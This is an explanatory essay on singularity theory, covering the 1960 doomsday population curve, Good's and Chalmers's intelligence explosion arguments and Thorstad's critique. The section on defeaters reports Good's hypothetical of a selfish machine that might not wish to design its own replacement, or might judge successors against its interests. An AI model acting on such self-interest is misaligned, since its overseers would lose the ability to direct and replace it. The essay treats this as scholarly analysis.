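# The technological singularity as a forecast of machine intelligence

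## What singularity theory claims

The technological singularity is a supposed period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to predict from earlier trends. Writers who expect it mostly argue in one of two ways. Some fit a curve to accelerating growth in computing, population or economic output and extrapolate to a date. Others, like the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, reason that machines will design better machines, and expect runaway improvement regardless of past trends. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, popularized the word "singularity" in the 1980s and 1990s.

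The word "singularity" is older, and it comes from an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with the mathematician, his friend of 25 years, about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". This progress seemed to them to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam gives the idea one sentence, with no date or quantity and no mention of machines or intelligence. A page later he calls von Neumann's forecasts of the Second World War amazingly correct, but adds that the calamity von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

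*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (Eden, 2016) traces the metaphor to black holes, where density becomes infinite or meaningless at the centre and no outside observer can see past the boundary. This reading suits later writers but seems less natural for a 1950s conversation between two mathematicians, who presumably thought first of a point where a function is not well-behaved.

### Three claims under one name

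Later writers gave the word many meanings. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine, a few of which are nearly opposites, such as progress that becomes infinite and the moment when progress begins to slow. Most of the literature falls into three groups, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguished on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), an organisation he founded. He gave each group a modest core claim and a strong one.

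Accelerating change is the claim that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the coming decades will bring more change than the same number of past decades. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

The limit of prediction, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon, starts from the fact that human brains have produced all technology so far. Minds smarter than human ones would make a future different in kind. The strong version holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable, on the ground that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, a person must play at Deep Blue's level. (Yudkowsky names Vinge as the advocate here, though Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable".)

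Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter minds get better at making still smarter ones. In his strong version of the idea, Yudkowsky compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction: each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

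Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the doubling of computing hardware about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and out to 2099. This forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because machines that think at the speed of transistors would not improve hardware at the pace set by human engineers.

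Even the modest versions can be true without one another. People could go on inventing at an accelerating rate for another century, with more researchers and better tools, and never build a machine that outthinks them. Machines could also surpass people without any acceleration. Sandberg calls this a linear takeover, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. If human intelligence is 100 on some scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, they draw level after 45 years and reach double the human score 50 years after that. This would produce the smarter minds that the event horizon requires, without a feedback loop or a steepening curve.

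An intelligence explosion does not require a long period of accelerating progress beforehand. It starts only when machines can design their successors, which could happen after a century of steady or even slowing progress. An explosion also doesn't have to make the future impossible to predict. In Yudkowsky's chess example, an amateur cannot predict Deep Blue's next move but can predict with great confidence who will win.

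Evidence for one of the three claims does not automatically support the other two. For example, a chart of falling computer prices supports accelerating change, but it is relevant to an intelligence explosion only with a further argument about how cheap computing affects AI design.

### When, and how fast afterwards

A singularity forecast usually includes both a date for human-level AI and a prediction of how fast events will move after that. Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) opens with a two-sentence epigraph in which Vinge combines the two predictions, saying that superhuman intelligence will come within thirty years and the human era will end "shortly after". The epigraph includes no argument for "shortly".

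Two forecasters can both predict a singularity in 2080 and still disagree about nearly everything that would matter to someone preparing for it. One might expect human-level AI in 2030 and think that machines will need fifty more years to far surpass people, while the other expects human-level AI in 2079 and thinks that one more year will be enough.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that advocates expect next. He responds to two defences of the hypothesis, by the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. Bostrom considers it highly likely that the takeoff will be either fast, lasting minutes, hours or days, or moderate, lasting months or years. In the model of Bostrom's that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown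 a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures depend on how hard each further improvement is and how long it takes to make, so a good forecast of when human-level AI will arrive does not support them.

### Three senses of discontinuity

Singularity writers often call the event a discontinuity. The word has at least three senses, and they need different evidence.

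Suppose the height of a city's tallest building has risen by two metres a year since records began, and a developer then opens one 200 metres taller than the last. That is a jump above a trend, because it adds a century of ordinary progress at once.

A lasting change in a trend's slope appears on a chart as a bend rather than a jump. If a savings account's interest rate rises from 2 to 6 per cent a year, the balance doesn't jump on the day of the change, but from then on it doubles every 12 years instead of every 35.

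Singularity theory also claims that there is a point past which prediction fails. Similarly, a harbour master can use the same method to predict tides for decades, until engineers build a barrage across the estuary. The water still rises and falls, but nobody can use the old method to predict when.

Eden has this last sense in mind when he writes that every careful account of the singularity combines acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity. He describes the discontinuity as a turning point in human history that people living before it cannot see past. A person can accept some of these claims without the others. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but sees no reason to rank the arrival of superintelligence above earlier leaps in the growth of complex systems. How much it would matter to humans is open to argument, and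 charts of past growth would not settle the question.

The senses of "singularity" are also mathematically distinct. Progress along a smooth curve, with no jumps, can still take a society past the point where its forecasts work. Observers may report a jump where the underlying quantity has none. Sandberg describes a sketch by Yudkowsky in which people hardly notice differences between machines well below human level but easily notice small differences near it. Steady progress would then look like no progress for decades, followed by a sudden leap.

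### The growth curves

Most of the curves in this literature come from one equation. Let A be the quantity that grows, t the time, k a constant that sets the pace and p the growth exponent:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the rate at which A changes. The exponent p determines how strongly that rate depends on the current level of A.

When p = 1, the rate is proportional to A, so A grows exponentially, with A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. Every doubling takes the same time, ln 2 / k, which is 13.9 years if k = 0.05 a year.

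With p above 1 the growth is hyperbolic, and something odd happens. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a neat way to see it: the time A needs for each small gain is that gain divided by the current rate, so the time to reach any height is the sum of all those small times. For p = 1 the sum grows without end as the height goes to infinity. For p above 1 it stays finite, and it comes to

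t∗ = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

This is the blow-up date, at which the curve becomes vertical. Before it, the level is A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/t∗)^(1/(p−1)).

If A₀ = 1, k = 0.05 a year and p = 2, the blow-up comes after 1 / 0.05 = 20 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the quantity reaches 2 after 10 years, 4 after 15 and 8 after 17.5, and it goes to infinity at 20.

The logistic curve adds a ceiling K to exponential growth: dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K). While A is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Growth is fastest when A reaches half the ceiling, then slows as A approaches K. The table compares the three curves, all starting from 1 with k = 0.05, and with a ceiling of 100 for the logistic.

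| Years | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) | Logistic (ceiling 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4 | 2.09 |
| 17.5 | 2.40 | 8 | 2.37 |
| 20 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 50 | 12.2 | no value | 11.0 |
| 100 | 148 | no value | 60 |

After five years the exponential and the hyperbola differ by about 4 per cent, which ordinary measurement error could hide. The logistic stays within 2 per cent of the exponential for twenty years, so a forecaster with only those years of data would be unlikely to find the ceiling. The blow-up date is also very sensitive to the exponent. With everything else the same, lowering p from 2 to 1.5 moves t∗ from 20 years to 40, and lowering it to 1.1 moves t∗ to 200 years.

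Sandberg found few if any writers who think a literal infinity is plausible, and complained that critics dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they take the word "singularity" in its mathematical sense. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that the model stops matching reality some time before t∗, so t∗ is the latest point by which something else must take over. This seems a fair defence of the model, but it leaves open what takes over and whether this happens just before t∗ or long before.

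Advocates of the singularity disagree about what kind of growth it requires. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) objects that many of them argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity. Thorstad, however, finds that most models of an intelligence explosion use faster growth. He also notes that exponential growth can be slow, since a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. Any rising curve can produce a weak singularity if it continues long enough. Even faster-than-exponential growth is not always enough for a strong one, because Ord shows that such growth does not always reach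 infinity in finite time.

The date of a forecast singularity depends on whether growth is modeled as hyperbolic or exponential. A hyperbola goes to infinity at a finite time, which gives the date directly. An exponential has no special point, so a forecaster must choose a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and defend that choice on other grounds.

### Four questions for a forecast

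The shape of a progress curve can depend on the scale used, even for a quantity as well defined as skill at chess. Players' ratings use the Elo scale, which is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of winning. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, and that the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. There is no agreed scale for intelligence in general.

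A curve's good fit to past data is weak support for a forecast until someone has fitted other curves to the same data. The table shows how long different curves can remain close to each other.

Ulam's sentence has no link to machine intelligence, and neither does population or economic output until somebody argues for one. This argument often gets the least attention, even though the forecast depends on it most.

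The question Thorstad presses hardest is why the trend should continue. Most advocates envisage a machine hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than the average person, so they have to show both that growth is fast now and that it will stay fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. Early growth alone is not enough evidence that it will last. Advocates also have to explain what makes each improvement lead to the next and what might use up the supply of improvements.

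## The 1960 population curve that ended on 13 November 2026

In November 1960, *Science* published *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). *Doomsday* fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of human population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and their article makes no claim about machine intelligence. But later singularity forecasters applied the same method to other quantities, and many of them rely on a similar feedback loop. The date has passed, so anyone can now compare the whole curve with what happened.

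### Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Foerster and colleagues started with animals that compete for food and space, whose growth per head falls as their numbers rise. Biologists had found that logistic curves fit populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

Humans could be different, they argued, because humans communicate. People can form coalitions, and a population with strong enough links between its members acts like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition may play that game better, in which case growth per head rises with numbers. In support they mentioned the growth of cities and of mass communication, and left the rest to the data. They wrote growth per head as a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants, which gives

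dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the general growth equation with p = 1 + 1/k, so any positive k makes growth hyperbolic.

### The fit

The authors gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and dropped any that seemed to copy another. (They left the 1958 figure itself out of the calculation.) The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The error range was 5.5 years either way on the date, 0.009 on the power, and 0.14 × 10¹¹ on the constant at the top. The estimates differed from the curve by about 7 per cent on average (as a root mean square). A power of 0.99 makes p about 2.01, so growth per head was almost exactly proportional to the number of people.

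The figure 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but its error of 5.5 years is too large to identify the day. According to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026), von Foerster chose Friday the 13th, which was also his birthday.

On this curve each doubling takes about half the time that remains. In 1960 the next doubling was due in 34 years, the one after that in 17 and the third in about 8. (The article prints a factor of 0.445 instead of 0.50, but this does not follow from the authors' own general equation.)

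"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also estimates how accurately earlier rulers could have dated doomsday with the same equation and the population figures of their day. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Any data that follow a hyperbola up to 1960 will give increasingly accurate estimates of its blow-up date as 1960 approaches, whether or not the population stays on the curve afterwards, so this improvement is not evidence that the forecast is right.

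The curve also fails when extended far enough into the past. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, although astronomers in 1960 thought the universe was about 24 billion years old. The paper offered this calculation as fun and noted that its assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back.

Even within the two thousand years, the fit looks worse against later estimates. The economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) lists 170 million people for the year 1 and 265 million for the year 1000, where the formula gives 95 million and 187 million. From 1650 to 1950 the formula stays within about 12 per cent of his figures. In the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev also finds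 exceptional agreement, but only from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. So the formula probably fits impressively for only three or four of the twenty centuries.

### Ahead of schedule, then behind

The table compares the formula with the actual population. The 1960 figure comes from Kremer, the next two from *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987), the 1994 figure from Moffett's *Population Question Revisited* (1994), and the 2026 figure from Kosmo. For 1999, the table uses the 6 billion that DeLong (1998) gives for 1998.

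| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual against formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8% above |
| Mid-1974 | 3.56 | 4.0 | 12% above |
| July 1987 | 4.72 | 5.0 | 6% above |
| Summer 1994 | 5.73 | 5.6 | 2% below |
| 1999 | 6.64 | about 6.0 | 10% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | under 8.3 | over two thirds below |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 | |

From the start, demographers called the article ridiculous and absurd in letters to *Science*, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Forscher berechneten 1960 den Weltuntergang* (2026). Kosmo reports that their main objection was that the population's doubling time cannot shrink without limit, because a pregnancy takes nine months. This rules out an infinite population but does little to challenge the curve in the preceding decades, because the formula's doubling time does not fall below nine months until the middle of 2025.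 Ediev's version, that biology limits how many children women can have, applies earlier, since the formula requires the population to grow by 10 per cent a year by 2017.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot replied to their critics in 1961 and again in 1962, in a paper whose title contrasted "projections" with "forecasts". The distinction was partly justified, because the subtitle of their original article says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the previous two millennia.

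For a long time, population data supported the curve more than its critics. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two later checks in *Science*, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The table supports Umpleby's title, and it shows that population was also above the formula's prediction in 1975. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the curve was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. As late as 1983, the physicist Richard Fowler's *Binary Population Growth Processes* argued that world population growth depends on the square of population size, which is the same law with p = 2.

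By the formula, average population growth should have risen from 1.6 per cent a year in the 1960s to 1.9 per cent in the 1970s and 2.4 per cent in the 1980s. In Kremer's figures, it fell from 2.0 to 1.9 to 1.8 per cent over the same decades. Actual growth slipped just below the curve's during the 1970s, and the total population was still ahead of the curve in 1987 only because of the lead it had built up earlier. Comparing totals was therefore a poor way to test whether the feedback loop still worked.

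World population fell below the curve in about 1993, according to IBTimes UK. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still above the curve at the half-way point, which he puts in 1994, but Moffett's rounded figure for that summer is already slightly below. The gap then widened quickly. The formula passes 8.3 billion, today's population, in 2004.

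Even if the blow-up comes at the late end of the error range, in 2032, and the other constants keep their values, the formula gives 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the actual population. The range of 5.5 years measured how precisely the data determined the date if the equation was correct, and did not account for the chance that the equation would stop fitting.

A forecaster can move the date by changing the formula's power. *End of the world in 2026?* plots the formula against newer data and finds that a blow-up in about 2100 also fits reasonably well if the power is 1.17 instead of 0.99. Willms added the data since 1960, concluded that they no longer support the model, and turned to curves that level off at a maximum population.

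### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer used two assumptions to explain why a larger population should grow faster, which von Foerster and colleagues had not explained in any detail. The first is that an invention costs the same however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and everybody can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population.

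The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Better technology supports more people, and population grows until income per head falls back to the level where births just replace deaths. Population therefore grows in step with technology. Together, the two assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population, so population follows a hyperbola with p = 2.

Kremer tested this on estimates from one million BC to 1990. Growth was about 0.52 percentage points a year faster for each extra billion people, and population size accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. The ancient figures are rough, but he points out that random errors would work against his result. If an estimate is too low, the growth that follows looks too fast, so small populations would seem to grow quickly.

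Kremer rejects the alternative that technology accelerated by itself and population merely followed. If population had no effect on technology, then to match the long-run data, the growth rate of technology would have to rise eightfold each time technology doubled. Technology doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold.

He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and so could not share inventions. Those with more land, and hence more people at the start, had faster technological change. This is arguably better evidence for the mechanism than the world curve, because many mechanisms could produce a curve of that shape.

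### How the loop broke

Kremer's simplest model predicts endless acceleration, but his fuller one does not. Population takes time to respond to better technology. While technology improved slowly, births could keep up and income per head hardly rose, but once technology improved faster than families could grow, it began to climb. More income means more surviving children when incomes are low, but tends to mean fewer births when they are high. Kremer's possible reasons include more education and higher wages, which mean that parents give up more pay for the time they spend on children.

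People still produced ideas, and ideas still produced wealth, but wealth no longer led to more people. Kremer stresses that population growth can slow this way without overpopulation or environmental collapse. In his figures, population growth peaked in the 1960s, just after von Foerster and colleagues published their paper.

Ediev adds that the rapid growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling death rates, especially among children. Once few children die, lowering death rates further adds little to population growth. He also cites surveys in which people almost everywhere say they want about two children.

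The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, IBTimes UK reports, which is about the cut von Foerster and colleagues had asked for. They wanted society to hold its population steady with a "peoplo-stat", and the proposals they listed included heavy taxes on families with more than two children. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and meant the equation as a warning.

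The Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* page announced a conference in Vienna for 12 and 13 November, with "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time" among its subjects. Participants discussed whether the warning could have prevented its own fulfilment. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that they gave examples of warnings that had worked, such as those about acid rain and the ozone layer. Population seems a weaker example, because rising incomes and a wish for smaller families would have lowered birth rates whether or not anyone had read the warning in *Science*.

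AI was also on the agenda in Vienna. Luke Kemp, an existential risk researcher affiliated with Cambridge, worried most that it would worsen existing problems such as mass surveillance and inequality. Hindustan Times also describes a fear that alarming forecasts advertise the technology, since a machine that could outwit everyone would appeal to investors.

In a recent *Science* article summarised by *Tiroler Tageszeitung*, the economist Javier Birchenall says he thinks von Foerster's mathematics was sound but mistakenly treated a temporary stage of demographic history as a universal law. To mock the opposite error of projecting a decline indefinitely, he applies Japan's present rate of natural decrease to the whole world and forecasts that no people will be left on 5 May 3108. He is similarly cautious about AI, where he says current progress may be real and important without leading to endless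 acceleration.

The close fit was decent evidence that a feedback loop had operated for several centuries, but not that the loop would continue once the world became generally prosperous, because the data covered no period of general prosperity. Evidence on how richer parents behave would have been more useful on that question than another thousand years of population counts.

### Machines in place of people

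The blogger Scott Alexander argued that if the loop broke because wealth stopped producing more inventors, a new way to turn wealth into inventors might repair it. He made the argument in an essay on the singularity that was "cancelled" in 1960, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) released as a recording. Money would buy computers, the computers would run AI researchers, and their ideas would make more money. The machines would not have to be smarter than human researchers, as long as more money could buy more of them. Alexander labelled the essay "very speculative" and credited most of its good ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

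Kremer's more general equation shows what the argument needs. It is

dA/dt = gN^ψ A^φ

where A is the level of technology, N the number of people and g a constant. The power ψ measures how much the flow of new ideas rises with the number of people, and φ how much existing technology helps or hinders further invention. Now let N be the number of machine researchers, and suppose that it rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes dA/dt = gA^(ψ+φ), apart from a constant, and growth is hyperbolic if ψ + φ is more than 1.

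Kremer derived rough values of 6/5 for ψ and 2/5 for φ from the long-run population record and modern growth rates. They add up to 1.6, which would be enough for a new blow-up date. But these values describe human inventors and rest on round assumptions, such as productivity growth of 2 per cent a year. If ideas become harder to find as technology advances, φ could be negative. If φ were −0.5, the sum would be 0.7, and growth would be slower than exponential even if the supply of machine researchers kept growing.

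Alexander's argument also depends on machines being able to do all the work of research. If some essential step still needs people, the number of people will again limit the pace. Someone must also keep spending the extra wealth on more machine researchers. The population loop failed at the corresponding step, when richer parents stopped having more children, and Alexander does not show that investors will behave differently.

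## Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's argument, unlike Alexander's, depends on a machine that is cleverer than people. The best-known version is in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He had already sketched it in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959).

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

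Good's argument has a small gap, because a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to improve on itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, closes this gap with the premise that people designed the machine. If people were able to design it, a better designer than people should be able to design a better machine.

Most of this is hard to deny if the machine exists, since by definition it is a better designer than any human. The explosion doesn't follow as easily, because each machine might be a smaller improvement than the last or take longer to design. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument doesn't specify the size of the improvements or the time between them.

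In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good explains that by "explosive" he means far faster than has ever happened in any science. He does not mean that anything would become infinite, but he expects medicine to make giant strides every month.

### Good's dates

The 1962 essay also describes a route to such a machine. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, engineers could then probably build one that matched a human baby, and for a small percentage more, one that matched the baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

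Good thought it "odds on" that machines could do more than search for information, translate languages and write uninspired music, but he admitted that he might be wrong.

By 1965, Good had extended his forecast. In a passage that Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century", but nobody built one in that time.

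Neither date comes from the argument, which is about what would happen if such a machine existed. The missed dates show that Good underestimated how hard it is to build one, but they are not evidence against his view of what it would do next. (Another of his guesses looks better today. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and the leading AI systems are now large neural networks.)

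### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers turned Good's few lines into a formal argument, so that opponents could see exactly which premise they had to reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
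2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

All three premises include the condition "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, and Chalmers considers both conservative. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

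Chalmers has two main arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. He accepts that evolution may have needed a great deal of luck. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside the objection that a machine might not really understand anything.

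The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction doesn't qualify, because people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Nor does brain emulation by itself, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent than the original. But programmers can usually improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. A critic who rejects this premise would have to hold that human intelligence is at or near a limit, either on what is possible or on what people can build. Chalmers finds neither very plausible.

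The third premise contains Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose the first AI+ is δ times as intelligent as its creators, and every machine in the series can build a successor that is better by the same ratio. After n generations, intelligence is δⁿ times the starting level. If δ is greater than 1, this eventually exceeds any given level.

Good's argument works only if an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and says it is the argument's most crucial assumption. It would be enough for the thesis to hold for one suitable kind of machine over perhaps a hundred generations.

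The argument could also apply to abilities other than intelligence, such as programming, if better programmers can write programs that are better programmers in turn. That explosion would matter to people only if gains in programming ability came with gains in other abilities they care about. Chalmers thinks this is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responded to 26 commentaries and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

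### What could stop a capable machine

A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, limited resources, disinclination and active prevention. He does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would reduce his conclusion to little more than the claim that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it.

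He thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is that people or machines will lack the motivation to bring it about, or will be motivated to prevent it. People might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might see that creating successors was not in their interests. Good had noticed the second possibility in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

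Chalmers is less confident that governments could prevent it. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, their consensus was that the United States would not try to stop AI research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first.

With this condition, the argument is about what machines would be able to do. A forecast needs a separate estimate of whether people will let them do it.

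### Ten per cent a generation

Suppose that people score 100 on some scale of intelligence and the first AI+ scores 110. In one case, every later machine also scores 10 per cent higher than its creator. In the other, each percentage gain is half the last, so 10 per cent is followed by 5 and then 2.5. Chalmers uses this second case to illustrate how the proportionality thesis could fail.

| Generation | Every gain 10% | Each gain half the last |
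|---|---|---|
| 0 (people) | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

With steady gains, intelligence grows without limit, and the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. If the gains halve each generation, intelligence converges on about 121.4. Every machine is still better than its creator in this second case, so Good's premises hold, yet there is no explosion.

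Halving is a harsh assumption, but milder ones can still limit growth. If each gain is nine tenths of the last, intelligence still levels off at about 265. Each gain has to be about 98 per cent as large as the one before for intelligence to reach a hundred times the human level from a first gain of 10 per cent. If the gains instead run 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 per cent and so on (10 divided by the generation number), intelligence has no upper limit, but it takes about 620 generations to double.

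The table has no time scale. Forty-nine generations would take 49 years at one a year, or about four years at one a month. To conclude "soon after", Chalmers needs the additional premise that machines beyond the human level will run on much faster hardware than brains and so take each step sooner.

The argument establishes that an intelligence explosion is logically possible. We can suppose without contradiction that each machine can build one 10 per cent better, and if enough of them do, the result is superintelligence. But we can't determine by logic alone which column the real world resembles. Yudkowsky later restated Good's argument as a question about how much a mind grows when it reinvests its gains in further improvement, and called that question an open problem.

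Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is weak. He expects that a 10 per cent rise in intelligence would, if anything, lead to breakthroughs and a next gain well above 10 per cent. His example is Alan Turing, whom he considers better at design than an average person by a relatively small margin. Turing designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important.

Thorstad objects that the Turing example is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics can grant that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still much worse at designing computers. If design ability is what matters, it's not obvious that Turing's lead over the average person was small,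 or that the machines he designed could design anything.

These criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little direct support. As a fallback, Chalmers argues that a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion. If a machine's intelligence stayed at 121 but it worked a thousand times faster than a person, it would still be an extraordinary researcher.

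### Why the gains might shrink

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones left are shrewder and swim deeper. In drug research, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that machines would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

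But progress doesn't necessarily slow when output per researcher falls. Thorstad's other example is Moore's law, which continued from 1971 to 2014 because companies enormously increased their research spending, even as research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold. He calls this unsustainable, and with human researchers it probably is, but in Good's scenario machines supply the extra research. The outcome then depends on whether research effort grows faster than discoveries get harder, and Thorstad acknowledges that some models of an explosion already include falling research productivity. His fishing argument refutes the simple assumption of proportionality, but it can't show that the loop will fail without measurements of both rates.

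Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, raises the separate problem of bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power supplies, which cannot plausibly all become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. His example shows only that a bottleneck would limit the speed-up, and a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year. Such a limit is a serious problem for Bostrom's fast takeoff, but a much smaller one for Chalmers, who allows decades.

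Growth also runs into physical limits. The best circuits have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits and that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources. But these limits would rule out superintelligence only if they were close to the human level, and he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper bound. Human brains probably face constraints that have little to do with intelligence. Good suggested that the head may be about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy, a constraint that doesn't apply to computers.

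Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the things that produce it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Exponential growth in intelligence would then need faster-than-exponential growth in computing. This is good evidence against inferring growth in intelligence directly from growth in hardware, but whether the gains are linear depends on the scale, as the chess ratings showed. Chalmers similarly concedes that his own argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on the logarithm of that measure.

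### How much there is to prove

All these objections support a more general one about the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis has a low prior probability, so its advocates need to give many excellent reasons to believe it. Showing that explosive growth is physically possible isn't enough. The population curve is one of his examples of fast growth that people wrongly projected forward.

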